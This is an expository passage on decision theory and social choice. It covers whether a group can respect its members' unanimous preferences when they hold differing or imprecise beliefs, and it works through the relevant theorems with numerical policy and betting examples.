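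*Aggregating Tastes, Beliefs, and Attitudes under Uncertainty* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2014) gives a less extreme policy example. A country is considering an expensive system to protect its fish from predators that will arrive if the sea warms by 3 degrees or more. If the sea warms less, the system will reduce the catch. The fishing industry expects at least 4 degrees of warming and wants the system. The technology industry expects only 2 degrees but also wants the system, because its firms will build it. If the fishing industry accepted the technology industry's forecast, it would oppose the system.

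### Whether such agreement should count

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, calls this *spurious unanimity*, because the members share a preference but not their reasons for it. He assumes that they are all rational and can state their reasons, so none of them has reasoned badly. On his view, an observer who ranks options for society also needs reasons, and people's preference for an option is not enough. They might all want a bridge without having considered how it would redirect trade. The observer should therefore look at why they want it. If their reasons conflict, Mongin concludes, their agreement has no normative standing.

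He thinks the familiar defenses of the principle support something else. Democracy gives authority to what citizens decide, but they might unanimously elect a candidate for strategic reasons even though many prefer someone else. Concern for welfare also differs from respect for preferences, because a smoker may prefer to go on smoking even though stopping would be better for him.

On the opposing view, people's preferences deserve respect whatever their grounds. Metschl points out that members may insist on their unanimous choice even when they know it rests on very different beliefs and values. This seems reasonable for Ann and Ben, who both prefer cheese on heads and wine on tails to the reverse. Under either arrangement exactly one of them gets a prize, so an outsider who cares equally about both has no reason to prefer the reverse. Overruling them would frustrate both for no expected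 benefit. Their agreement therefore seems a good enough reason to give them what they want, even though it is as spurious as the duellists'.

So spurious unanimity may fail to justify a choice without giving society any reason to oppose it. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society should not use the men's agreement to justify the duel, and they leave open whether it should take place. Mongin's stronger claim is harder to accept when the agreement harms nobody.

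His definition also needs to limit which differences count. He includes the members' exact probabilities and utilities among their reasons, so a strict reading would make almost every agreement spurious. Suppose Britain puts the chance of severe warming at 50 percent and France at 60, and both value the sea wall as in the first version of that example. Both want to build it, and either would still want to if it adopted the other's estimate. The two industries would still agree about the fish if both expected 4 degrees of warming, but not if both expected 2. The duelists would not agree to fight under any shared belief. How well an agreement holds up when members adopt each other's beliefs seems a better guide to its authority than whether their reasons are identical.

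It also matters whether society has an opinion of its own. Raiffa's original example involved a panel of experts, and he thought the decision maker should follow the averages even against their unanimous advice. Gilboa and colleagues treat this case as similar to the duel. Metschl is less sure, because society can judge a duel for itself, whereas Raiffa's decision maker has no opinion beyond the experts'.

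### What a group can give up

One way out is to let the value of an outcome to the group depend on the state. The group can then adopt the average of Ann's and Ben's valuations from the previous section and satisfy the strong Pareto principle. For example, it can put heads at 0.5 and value cheese at 0.7 on heads and 0.3 on tails. It can also put heads at 0.9 and value cheese at about 0.39 on heads and 1.5 on tails. If it adjusts the value of wine in the same way, it ranks every act as before, so we can no longer infer its beliefs from its preferences.

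Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane examined this solution in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991). Allowing tastes to vary is enough to produce a continuum of compromises, but it leaves each agent's probabilities and utilities badly underdetermined. To determine these, they used a version of a method by Karni, Schmeidler and Vind, which also considers what an agent would prefer if the states had certain given probabilities, and the general impossibility returned. Mongin shows that, under this method, a two-member group must adopt one member's probability for each state unless the members have the same tastes in that state. This exception can matter, as when two vacationers want different things in good weather but are both indifferent among all the options in bad weather.

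Individuals have a milder form of the same problem. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *State-Dependent Utilities*, note that even an agent with fixed tastes has a unique probability function only once we choose which outcomes to treat as constant in value. Suppose a euro is worth one dollar on heads and two dollars on tails, and an agent who cares only about expected winnings is indifferent between a dollar on heads and a dollar on tails. These preferences imply a probability for heads of 1/2 if a dollar has constant value, but 1/3 if a euro does. This weakens the complaint that the group's beliefs are underdetermined, though people can often agree on what to treat as constant.

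Another response is to weaken the Pareto principle. Gilboa and colleagues apply it only to acts whose outcomes have probabilities on which everyone agrees, and the group can then take weighted sums of both beliefs and utilities. They worry that if combining everyone's preferences were impossible, a government might feel free to ignore minorities. But under their weaker principle, the group may reject something every member wants, as when averaging ranks x above y even though Alice and Bob both choose y. Metschl objects that it also leaves open when a group should respect a unanimous choice that depends on disputed probabilities.

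*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) also requires the group to update its beliefs correctly as evidence comes in. Under a minimal Pareto condition and continuity, the only rules that meet this requirement combine utilities linearly and probabilities geometrically. The geometric rule raises each member's probability for a state to the power of that member's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them so that the probabilities of all states sum to 1. With equal weights, Alice and Bob's group then gives state 1 a probability of about 0.43, but it still prefers x.

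Danan and colleagues show that the group must still copy one member even if its own beliefs can be imprecise, provided that it keeps a single utility function and all the members have precise, distinct beliefs and diverse tastes. Tastes are diverse in their sense if, for each member, there are two sure outcomes between which only that member has a preference. The argument about Ann and Ben shows why. If the group gives weight to both, every probability function in its credal set must assign heads both 0.3 and 0.7, so the set would be empty.

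*Robust Social Planning* (2025) reaches a similar result for a planner who may use any subset of the convex hull of the members' beliefs. To maximize welfare, the planner picks one member's belief. Requiring the planner to use the whole hull does not make aggregation possible either.

The group can keep the full Pareto principle only if its tastes are imprecise as well as its beliefs, as they are under the unanimity rule. Ann and Ben's group then can't even rank getting wine for certain against getting cheese for certain.

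## The full Pareto principle for imprecise members: beliefs in the intersection

Ann and Ben's group had to copy one of them because the probability of heads cannot be both 0.3 and 0.7. Suppose instead that Ann finds anything from 0.2 to 0.5 plausible and Ben anything from 0.4 to 0.8, so both accept probabilities from 0.4 to 0.5. Danan and colleagues prove that the group needs this kind of overlap, and that with it the group can respect every preference its members share, count the interests of both, and still have a single utility function.

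### The theorem

The theorem assumes that the members and the group all have unambiguous preferences. It also assumes that the members' tastes are diverse, as Ann's and Ben's are. The group then satisfies the Pareto principle if and only if

u_0 = θ_1 × u_1 + θ_2 × u_2 + … + θ_n × u_n + γ, and

P_0 ⊆ ∩ P_i, where the intersection covers every member i with θ_i > 0.

The weights θ_i are non-negative, at least one is positive, and γ is a constant. The utility function is Harsanyi's weighted sum, but the condition on beliefs is new. The group may treat a probability function as plausible only if every member with positive weight does. It can use the whole intersection of those members' sets or any closed, convex part of it, including a single function.

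### Why the Commission cannot use 55 percent

If both governments count, and the French range is 10 to 50 percent and the British range is 40 to 60 percent, the European Commission has to stay between 40 and 50 percent.

To see why 55 percent fails, suppose France wants to develop a stretch of low-lying coast. The project changes France's utility by −1 if severe warming comes and by +1 if it does not, and makes no difference to Britain. At a probability p of severe warming, France expects to gain

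(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p.

France's expected change from the project falls from 0.8 at a probability of 10 percent to 0 at 50 percent, so France weakly prefers the project at every probability it finds plausible. Britain is indifferent, so the Pareto principle requires the Commission to weakly prefer the project. But at 55 percent the expected change is −0.10 for France, and also −0.10 for the group if France has a weight of 1. A Commission that found any probability above 50 percent plausible could therefore not weakly prefer the project.

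Suppose a British project changes Britain's utility by +3 if severe warming comes and by −2 if it does not, and France is indifferent. If the probability of severe warming is p, the expected change in Britain's utility is 5p − 2, which runs from 0 to 1 over Britain's range of 40 to 60 percent. Below 40 percent the expected change is negative (at 35 percent it is −0.25), so the Pareto principle rules out those probabilities for the group.

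This cannot happen between 40 and 50 percent. For example, 45 percent lies in both governments' ranges, so if both weakly prefer f to g, neither expects to do worse under f than under g at that probability. The weighted sum of their expected changes is then at least zero. The same argument works for every probability function in the intersection, which proves one direction of the theorem.

The argument depends on the assumption of diverse tastes, which guarantees that each member faces some decisions that matter to nobody else. If Britain valued the coastal project as France does, its expected value for the project would range from −0.2 to 0.2, so it could not rank the project. The governments would then share no preference about it, and the Commission could use 55 percent without overruling anyone.

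The theorem does not apply to the unanimity rule, under which a group with diverse tastes has no single utility function. A Commission that followed that rule could satisfy the full Pareto principle without keeping its beliefs in the intersection.

### Steps of the proof

It remains to show that the beliefs of a group satisfying the Pareto principle must lie in the intersection. Danan and colleagues start with constant acts, which have the same outcome in every state. Beliefs don't affect how anyone ranks these acts, so Harsanyi's theorem applies and the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions. Because tastes are diverse, the weights are unique.

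The next step looks at the amount, p(s) × u(x), that outcome x in state s contributes to an act's expected utility. Danan and colleagues show that the Pareto principle holds only if the group's contributions are a combination of the members'. For every p_0 in P_0, there must be a function p_i in each member's credal set such that

p_0(s) × u_0(x) = Σ θ_i × p_i(s) × u_i(x) + c(s)

for every state s and outcome x. The term c(s) may vary with the state but not with the outcome. This is called a cone condition, because a cone is a set that contains every positive multiple of its members, and the proof allows any such multiples of the members' contributions. If the condition failed, there would be two acts that every member weakly ranks one way and the group does not. The weights have to be the same θ_i as before, because adding up the equation over all states gives the group's utility function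 again.

Now compare two outcomes, x and y, in the same state. The term c(s) cancels, and substituting the weighted sum for u_0 leaves

Σ θ_i × [p_0(s) − p_i(s)] × [u_i(x) − u_i(y)] = 0.

Because tastes are diverse, we can choose x and y so that only France has a preference between them. Every other member's term is then zero, so France's term must also be zero. If France has a positive weight, p_0(s) must therefore equal France's p_i(s). The same holds in every state, so p_0 belongs to France's credal set. The same argument applies to every member with positive weight, so p_0 lies in the intersection of their credal sets.

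Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, gives a shorter proof of this direction using the separating hyperplane theorem, by which a flat boundary can separate any closed convex set from a point outside it. If the group uses a function p* outside France's credal set, the boundary yields an act that affects only France. France weakly prefers this act to some sure outcome under every function in its set, but the act is worse than that outcome under p*. The coastal project is such an act, with p* at 55 percent.

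### What a single member can exclude

The group's beliefs must be at least as precise as those of every member with positive weight. The Commission's range is at most 10 points wide, while France's is 40 and Britain's is 20. Adding a member with positive weight can narrow the group's range but never widen it, the reverse of what happens under the unanimity rule. If Spain joins and puts severe warming at 45 to 70 percent, the Commission's range must lie between 45 and 50 percent. Kurata and Nakamura derive the opposite requirement, that P_0 contain the intersection, from a principle about when a group should withhold judgment.

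The size of a member's weight makes no difference, as long as it is positive. If Spain is certain that the chance is 45 percent, the Commission must adopt 45 percent even if Spain's weight is a thousandth of France's. Danan and colleagues describe such a member as forcing its "certitude" on society, and they note that Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker observed a similar pattern in an experiment. Two precise members with different beliefs cannot both have positive weight, so the impossibility for precise believers is a special case.

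Disagreement between France and Britain has a strange effect on the Commission's beliefs:

| French range | British range | Beliefs open to the Commission if both count |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 50 percent | 40 to 60 percent | 40 to 50 percent |
| 10 to 41 percent | 40 to 60 percent | 40 to 41 percent |
| 10 to 40 percent | 40 to 60 percent | exactly 40 percent |
| 10 to 39 percent | 40 to 60 percent | none |

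As France's beliefs move away from Britain's, the Commission has to become more certain, until it can no longer take both governments' beliefs into account. One would normally expect growing disagreement to make a group less certain.

In the last row, the Commission can satisfy the Pareto principle only by giving one government zero weight. If it gives Britain zero weight, it will accept any loss to Britain for the slightest gain to France. Britain's interests would be ignored because of its opinion about the climate, and the theorem provides no basis for choosing which government to exclude. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) calls the theorem "a partial possibility result", which seems fair given how much depends on the overlap in beliefs.

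The sudden change between 40 and 39 percent occurs because, once the ranges no longer meet, the governments can find a bet that both want, like the duel but with much less at stake. Suppose France pays Britain 60.5 units of utility if severe warming comes, Britain pays France 39.5 if it does not, and each also pays a fee of 0.1. France expects to gain at least 0.4 at every probability of severe warming up to 39 percent, and Britain expects the same at every probability from 40 percent up. But together they lose 0.2 whatever happens, so if the Commission weights them equally, it has to oppose the bet under any beliefs.

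Nakamura points out that research on markets has found the same condition. Billot, Chateauneuf, Gilboa and Tallon showed in 2000 that when total wealth is not at risk, traders with credal sets have nothing to gain from betting with each other exactly when their sets share at least one probability function. *Individual and Collective Welfare in Risk Sharing with Many States* (2024) adds that, when there are many states, two agents can gain appreciably from trade only if one of them has a credal set of small volume. This suggests that very confident members are the main threat to the overlap.

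Volume is only a rough guide to confidence, however. Suppose exactly one of three suspects, A, B and C, committed a crime. One detective is certain only that A is innocent, another only that B is, and a third only that C is. The space of all probability functions can be drawn as a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty that a particular suspect is guilty. Each detective's set is then one edge of the triangle, which has no area even though the detective has no view about which of the other two suspects is guilty.

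Any two of the detectives share one probability function, which makes the remaining suspect certainly guilty, but no function is common to all three. The group would therefore have to drop one detective but could keep the other two. It would have to follow a single member only if every pair of credal sets were disjoint, which is the case that *Robust Social Planning* identifies as dictatorial.

### When the overlap is a reasonable belief

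Danan and colleagues mention two situations in which members are likely to have overlapping credal sets. They may have different pieces of partial evidence that are consistent with one another, or they may all start from the same probabilistic model without fully trusting it.

When each member has only part of the evidence, the intersection can be exactly the right belief. With the urn of 30 black balls and 70 that are red or blue, one person might learn that at least 20 are blue, and another that at most 40 are. Their ranges for the chance of drawing blue are then 0.2 to 0.7 and 0 to 0.4. These overlap from 0.2 to 0.4, which is what anyone with both pieces of information would believe. Likewise, if one detective has correctly cleared A and the other has correctly cleared B, the group should be certain that C is guilty. In both examples, the group is more precise than its members because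 each member knows something the other does not.

*Robust Social Planning* calls it natural to restrict a group to the intersection, and cites other authors who call the intersection the "domain of consensus" or the "common core of agreement". But the consensus is only about which probability functions are plausible. A single member can exclude one that everyone else accepts. If Britain and a dozen other governments found 55 percent plausible but France did not, the intersection would exclude it.

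This is fine if France has evidence against 55 percent, but France may be overconfident. Suppose its evidence supports a range of 10 to 60 percent, but it reports 10 to 41. The Commission then has to stay between 40 and 41 percent, when France's evidence would have allowed anything from 40 to 60. A member can narrow the group's range by narrowing its own, so the rule gives overconfident members more influence. This is a practical worry, since *Robust Social Planning* cites an experiment by Banuri and colleagues in which policy professionals tended to have biased beliefs. Even so, the paper's own planner gives more weight to members with smaller credal sets out of respect for their confidence, which makes sense only if more confident members tend to have better evidence.

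A defender of the Pareto principle could reply that the Commission only has to respect what the governments want, even if it doesn't think France is right. Nakamura gives this reply some support by showing that two much weaker requirements together lead to the intersection. The first is that the group respects unanimous rankings of sure outcomes. The second, which Nakamura calls Liberalism, is that the group follows each member's preference between some acts that affect only that member, as when someone chooses the color of their own shirt. Liberalism covers the coastal project. Britain is indifferent to the project, so the governments aren't agreeing for conflicting reasons, and the complaint about spurious unanimity doesn't apply.

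Still, the Commission could respect France's authority over its own coast by letting France decide about the coast. Applying France's limits on what is plausible to every decision, including those that mostly affect Britain, concedes much more. A Commission with one credal set and one utility function can't do the first without the second, which seems to me a reason to doubt the model of the group rather than France's right to decide.

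### Members who find some priors more plausible than others

A credal set divides probability functions, or *priors*, into plausible and implausible ones, with nothing in between. This might seem to explain why moving France's limit from 40 to 39 percent matters so much. Nakamura studies a model in which plausibility comes in degrees. Each agent has a penalty function c, and weakly prefers f to g if and only if

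E_p(f) + c(p) ≥ E_p(g) for every probability function p.

The penalty is zero for the priors the agent finds most plausible and higher for less plausible ones. A high penalty makes the inequality easy to satisfy, so an implausible prior seldom blocks a preference. An ordinary credal set is the special case where the penalty is zero inside the set and infinite outside it.

The problem is worse when some priors are more plausible than others. Nakamura proves that, with diverse tastes, the Pareto principle requires the group's utility function to be a weighted sum as before, and the group's penalty c_0(p) to be at least θ_i × c_i(p) for every member i. Since the group must assign a penalty of zero to some prior, every member with positive weight must assign zero to that prior too. These members therefore have to share a *most* plausible prior, not just a plausible one.

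For example, suppose France's penalty is 1,000 × (p − 0.40)² and Britain's is 1,000 × (p − 0.41)². Neither rules out any probability entirely, and their best estimates are one point apart. Now offer them a small bet:

| | If severe warming comes | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Change for France | −5.97 | +4.03 |
| Change for Britain | +5.93 | −4.07 |
| Total | −0.04 | −0.04 |

At 40 percent, France expects to gain 0.03. At 40.5 percent it expects to lose 0.02, but the penalty there is 0.025, which exceeds the loss. The penalty also offsets France's losses at every other probability, so France prefers the bet, and by the same calculation so does Britain. A Commission that weights them equally loses 0.04 in either state. The penalty is zero at a prior the Commission finds most plausible, so it can't weakly prefer the bet. The example works because the stakes are small. A penalty is a fixed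 amount of utility, so when little is at stake it exceeds the expected loss at almost every probability except the member's best estimate.

These preferences can be intransitive. In one of Nakamura's examples, the penalty is 2p, where p is the probability of a certain state. An agent with this penalty weakly prefers a payoff of 2 in that state to a payoff of 4, because 2p + 2p equals 4p. By the same reasoning it weakly prefers 4 to 6, but it does not weakly prefer 2 to 6. One could reasonably hesitate to let a group follow weak preferences like these. But the France and Britain example above is harder to dismiss, because both strictly prefer the bet.

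Nakamura defends the model by arguing that transitivity would turn it back into one with ordinary credal sets. Requiring transitivity only of the group doesn't help, because the group then has an ordinary credal set that may include only priors that all the weighted members find most plausible.

### Choosing beliefs within the overlap

When the members share beliefs, the group still has to decide which shared beliefs to use. Mudekereza (2025), in *Robust Aggregation of Preferences* (a 2026 revision of *Robust Social Planning*), studies a planner who worries that the members' beliefs are incorrect. This planner can aggregate the members' beliefs only if they have different tastes and some beliefs in common. The members may use maxmin or another cautious rule, because the analysis applies the Pareto principle only to their unambiguous preferences.

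In *Robust Social Planning*, this planner judges each policy by a worst case that includes probability functions outside P_0. The planner adds a penalty for a function's distance from P_0, so a distant function matters only if the policy does very badly under it. Each member's credal set contains every probability function within some distance of a *reference model*, the member's best estimate. If the planner has to use the whole intersection, it evaluates each policy with a weighted average of these reference models, and the weights change from policy to policy. Similarly, a simple maxmin planner with a range of 40 to 50 percent evaluates the French coastal project at 50 percent and the British project at 40.

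The planner's belief stops changing if the intersection contains a single function. *Robust Social Planning* proves that, for a broad family of distance measures, this happens when all the members' sets have the same critical radius. Suppose Ann's best estimate is 0.3, Ben's is 0.7, and each allows for an error of up to 0.2. Their ranges meet only at 0.5, so the group adopts the average. If they allowed for errors of up to 0.19, their ranges would not meet, and at 0.21 they would overlap from 0.49 to 0.51. The result therefore requires the radius to have exactly the right value, which real groups can't count on.

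*Robust Social Planning* also lets the planner choose whichever set of beliefs makes the best available policy look most valuable. Suppose a project is worth 10p − 4 to the group, where p is the probability of severe warming, and the alternative is worth 0. The members share the range from 40 to 50 percent for p. A maxmin planner who keeps the whole range values the project at 0, while one who adopts exactly 50 percent values it at 1, so this method selects 50 percent. But the project's higher value at 50 percent is no evidence that severe warming is that likely.

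## Weaker Pareto principles: beliefs within the range of the members

If France puts the chance of severe warming at 10 to 30 percent and Britain puts it at 40 to 60 percent, the European Commission can't satisfy the full Pareto principle without giving one government's interests zero weight. Economists have proposed several weaker principles that would let it give weight to both. Each requires the group to respect some of its members' agreements and allows it to ignore the others. The aim is to let the group ignore spurious unanimity, as in the duel, while respecting as many other agreements as possible.

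### Which agreements count

Gilboa and colleagues, who introduced the duel, restrict the principle to acts they call lotteries. An act is a lottery if the members agree on the probability of every event that its outcome depends on. *Common-belief Pareto* requires the group to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. A bet on a coin that everyone thinks is fair is a lottery, but a bet on severe warming isn't if the governments disagree about how likely it is.

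*Common-taste Pareto* applies to two acts when all the members have the same utilities over the acts' outcomes, up to scale and zero point. If every member then weakly prefers f to g, the group must too. The economist Xiangyu Qu proposed a version in 2015 for acts that mix two fixed outcomes, one of which everyone prefers, and Danan and colleagues generalized it. The principle applies to the sea wall if the wall is worth 6 to both governments when severe warming comes and −4 when it doesn't. It still applies if France instead gains 9 or loses 6, since that changes only the scale. If France gains 6 or loses 9, the tastes differ and the principle doesn't apply.

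Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, in *Pareto efficiency with different beliefs* (2014), propose *unanimity Pareto*, which applies when every member prefers f to g under each member's beliefs, not only their own.

*No-betting Pareto* respects more agreements. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) require everyone affected by the choice to prefer f under their own beliefs. There must also be a single probability function under which they would all prefer f, though none of them has to hold it.

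In one of their examples, Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose a $1 million investment if it fails. She thinks success is 90 percent likely but won't risk her own money. Barry, who runs a venture capital fund, puts the chance of success at 30 percent and offers the $1 million in return for half the profit. At 30 percent, he expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. He would expect more at 90 percent, and Agnes risks nothing, so both would want the deal at either probability.

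| Agreement | Common-belief | Common-taste | Unanimity | No-betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An apple lover and a banana lover swap fruit | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two governments with the same tastes build a sea wall, at 50 and 60 percent | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agnes and Barry start the company | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The fishing and technology industries want to protect the fish | No | No | No | Yes |
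| The duel | No | No | No | No |

The two industries would still agree about the fish if both expected 4 degrees of warming, so their agreement passes the no-betting test. It fails unanimity Pareto because they would not agree if both expected 2 degrees.

Danan and colleagues show that every common-taste agreement also passes unanimity Pareto, and that every agreement that passes unanimity Pareto also passes the no-betting test. Common-taste Pareto is therefore weaker than the other two principles, and the full Pareto principle is stronger than all three. Common-belief agreements also pass unanimity Pareto, because if everyone accepts the same odds, it doesn't matter whose beliefs we use.

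Billot and Qu (2021) propose another variant, belief-proof Pareto, in *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*. It restricts unanimity to beliefs that society can consider reasonable. For members with precise credences, Billot and Qu prove that the principle is equivalent to taking one weighted average of the members' utilities and another of their probabilities.

### Agreed odds can leave the group outside the members' range

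Common-belief Pareto is a weak constraint when there are few states. If Ann gives heads probability 0.3, Ben gives it 0.7, and they can bet only on the coin, the only lotteries are acts whose outcomes don't depend on the coin.

Gilboa and colleagues assume that the members can divide any event into ever less likely ones, which guarantees many events whose probabilities they agree on. Suppose every member gives event E a probability of one half. Each is then indifferent between a prize if E happens and the same prize if it doesn't. The group must be indifferent too, so it must also give E a probability of one half. Gilboa and colleagues use constraints like this to prove that the principle holds exactly when the group's probability function is a linear combination of the members' probability functions and its utility function is a linear combination of their utility functions.

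But a linear combination can have negative weights. If Ann and Ben disagree only about the coin, the group could weight Ben's beliefs by 1.5 and Ann's by −0.5, which puts the probability of heads at 0.9. Suppose the two have identical tastes. Both would prefer a sure 0.8 to a ticket worth 1 if the coin lands heads, but the group would prefer the ticket. Gilboa and colleagues remark that their condition implies a separate condition for members with identical tastes, which makes the separate one superfluous. This is true for indifference but not for preferences like this one. They also note that further conditions, adapted from Harsanyi and Mongin, exclude negative weights.

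### The common-taste theorem

Common-taste Pareto does keep the group within its members' range. Danan and colleagues assume that the members and the group have unambiguous preferences, and that there are two sure outcomes, x and y, such that every member strictly prefers x to y. The group then satisfies the principle if and only if

u_0 = θ_1 × u_1 + θ_2 × u_2 + … + θ_n × u_n + γ, and

P_0 ⊆ conv(P_1 ∪ P_2 ∪ … ∪ P_n).

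As before, the weights θ_i are non-negative and at least one is positive. The theorem does not require the members' tastes to be diverse, so it also covers members with identical tastes.

With a French range of 10 to 30 percent and a British range of 40 to 60, the hull runs from 10 to 60 percent. A project worth 9 to each government if severe warming comes and −1 if it doesn't shows why the Commission can't go below 10. At probability p the project is worth 10p − 1, which runs from 0 to 2 for France and from 3 to 5 for Britain. Both governments weakly prefer it to doing nothing, but if the Commission's probability were 5 percent, it would value the project at −0.5. A project worth −4 if severe warming comes and 6 if it doesn't rules out beliefs above 60 percent in the same way.

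Probabilities between 30 and 40 percent create no such conflict, even though neither government finds them plausible, because averaging beliefs never reverses a shared preference. The Commission may adopt exactly 35 percent as its belief, or exactly 20, exactly 50, or any range between 10 and 60.

It can be reasonable for a Commission to adopt a number that both governments reject. If a French model gives 20 percent and a British one gives 50, and the Commission thinks each is equally likely to be correct, averaging them gives 35 percent. That number would be harder to defend if both governments had good evidence against 35 itself.

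The proof needs only the outcomes x and y. All the members have the same tastes over acts that yield x, y or a mixture of the two, so on these acts they can differ only in their beliefs. An argument like the one for the full principle then shows that each function in P_0 is a combination of functions from the members' sets, with non-negative weights. The weights add up to 1 because each function's probabilities do.

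The theorem sets an outer limit on the group's beliefs but doesn't require the group to keep any member's beliefs. A lower limit requires a separate principle, such as Kurata and Nakamura's.

### How much agreement survives

Common-taste Pareto covers few real policies, since few affect everybody in the same proportion, but deriving the theorem takes only one pair of outcomes, such as one in which both governments escape flood damage and one in which both suffer it. A group that satisfies the theorem also respects many agreements between members with different tastes. If every member gains under every function in every member's credal set, then every member gains under any weighted average of those functions, and the weighted sum of their utilities rises too. This is why, as Danan and colleagues find, a group with unambiguous preferences satisfies common-taste Pareto exactly when it satisfies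 unanimity Pareto. Such a group would approve Agnes and Barry's company.

The principle offers less protection for a member's own affairs. The French coastal project is worth 1 − 2p to France and makes no difference to Britain. France wants it at every probability from 10 to 30 percent. But Britain is indifferent between outcomes that France ranks, so the project isn't a common-taste act, and a Commission that adopts 55 percent may reject it. The theorem would even let the Commission count only French interests and use only British beliefs.

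Danan and colleagues remark that their result would still hold if the definition disregarded members whom a choice doesn't affect. The coastal project appears to be a counterexample, because under that definition it would count as a common-taste act and the Commission could no longer use 55 percent.

The group may also overrule agreements that harm nobody. Ann and Ben both prefer cheese on heads and wine on tails to the reverse. Suppose the group gives wine a value of 2, cheese a value of 1 and heads a probability of 0.6, as the theorem allows. It then values their preferred arrangement at 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 and the reverse at 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so it chooses the reverse. Billot and Vergopoulos (2014) object that weakening the Pareto principle can lead to puzzling cases in which society contradicts a unanimous preference. The theorem doesn't require this choice, however. With equal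 values and a probability of 0.5, the group would be indifferent and could let Ann and Ben's preference break the tie.

### Is the range too wide or too narrow?

A range of 10 to 60 percent leaves many choices undecided. The original sea wall, worth 10p − 4 to each government, has a value of −1 at 30 percent and 1 at 50 percent, so the principle doesn't determine whether the Commission should build it. As under the unanimity rule, adding members can widen the range but never narrow it. Danan and colleagues claim only that the principle always provides minimal guidance, which is more than the full principle provides when beliefs don't overlap.

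With more than two states, the hull can be more informative. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler describe two people, Amy and Bruce, who give three states the following probabilities:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Bruce | 0.3 | 0.325 | 0.375 |

Both members think state 3 is at least as likely as state 2, so the same holds under every belief in the hull. In general, the group keeps every comparison of likelihood on which all its members agree.

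Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler don't think a belief that justifies a shared preference has to lie in the hull of the members' beliefs. In their example, Amy prefers f to g whenever state 1 is more likely than state 3, and Bruce prefers f to g whenever state 2 is more likely than state 1. Probabilities of 0.325, 0.375 and 0.3 for states 1, 2 and 3 would justify both preferences, but no belief in the hull does. They still count this as a genuine agreement. When people disagree, at least one must be wrong, and perhaps they all are. If we treated the members' probabilities as estimates of a true value, a sensible margin of error would normally extend beyond them. On this view, even a range of 10 to 60 percent may be too narrow for the Commission.

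### Telling trades from bets

Allowing any shared belief has a practical advantage, because a regulator who knows the parties' utilities can apply the no-betting test without knowing their beliefs. Suppose two people bet a dollar each on whether the price of oil will exceed $100 a barrel. One gives this a probability of 2/3 and the other 1/3, so both are willing to bet. No shared belief could justify the bet for both, because it would have to put the probability both above and below 1/2.

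Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler prove that no such bet passes if the parties' starting wealth is certain, they want more money and they don't enjoy risk. Under a shared belief, each would have to expect more money than before, but a bet only moves money between them. Agnes and Barry's deal passes because it funds a company that neither would have started alone.

The result of the test can depend on which states we list. We could add to the duel a state in which both pistols misfire and the two men become heroes, an outcome worth 1 to each. Both would want to fight if they were certain of this state, so the duel now passes the test, even though neither man thinks it possible. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler acknowledge the problem and advise care in choosing the states. Principles that rely only on the members' actual beliefs avoid the problem, since nobody gives the extra state any probability.

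The no-betting test also works better for single trades than for forming a group's beliefs. The French coastal project passes the test because it affects only France and a belief of 20 percent supports it. But if a group with one credal set and one utility function respected every such agreement, its beliefs would again be limited to the intersection of its members' beliefs, and no group belief would be possible when those don't overlap. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler avoid this problem by not requiring society to rank all acts.

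*Regulation based on differences in beliefs* raises a difficulty for regulators who judge trades one at a time. It proposes that a regulator should allow any trade between people with identical beliefs, allow several unrelated trades of this kind together, and allow each trade in an unrelated pair if it allows the pair. Only allowing everything meets all three conditions.

An example with four traders shows how the conditions can combine. An optimist about oil prices bets on a rise, and an oil producer with the same beliefs takes the other side as insurance against a fall. A pessimist bets on a fall, and an airline with the same beliefs takes the other side as insurance against a rise. The regulator allows both trades. But the same four positions also make up a bet between the optimist and the pessimist, and an exchange of insurance between the producer and the airline. The conditions then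 imply that the regulator must allow the bet on its own. The third condition seems the easiest to reject, because the four trade partly for insurance, while the optimist and the pessimist on their own are just gambling.

### Judging by the whole range

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, imagine a planner who is sure that some members' beliefs are distorted but doesn't know whose. Under their *belief-neutral* criterion, one option is worse than another only if it is worse under every weighted average of the members' beliefs.

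They illustrate it with a bet about a pillow. Joe is 90 percent sure the filling is natural, and Bob is 90 percent sure it is artificial. The loser will pay the winner $100, but they have to destroy the pillow to find out, and the winner will pay $50 to replace it. Each expects to gain 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = $35. Whichever belief the planner uses, the $100 only changes hands and the $50 is lost, so a planner who weights Joe and Bob equally rejects the bet.

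A second version of the criterion, which needs no weights, classes an allocation as inefficient if, under every belief in the hull, some alternative would benefit someone and hurt nobody. The alternative may differ from one belief to the next. Under Joe's belief, the bet transfers an average of $80 from Bob to Joe, so both would do better if Bob gave Joe $80 and they left the pillow alone.

The criterion does not rank two options if which one is better depends on the belief chosen from the hull. Suppose Bob is 90 percent sure that the pillow is poisonous, and removing a poisonous pillow is worth $100 to the public. If the chance of poison is q, destroying the pillow is worth 150q − 50 dollars, which is −$35 by Joe's estimate of q and $85 by Bob's.

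However, the criterion can recommend something that no member wants. Brunnermeier and colleagues discuss motorists who know the average risk of an accident but think accidents happen to others. Suppose each of two motorists puts their own risk at zero and the other's at 20 percent. Wearing a seat belt costs 5 and saves 100 in an accident, so neither wants a law that makes both wear one. But under either motorist's beliefs, or any average of them, the law saves 20 in total and costs 10. The case for the law depends on assuming that the motorists are deluded, which seems fair here, since they can't both be right about who is at risk.

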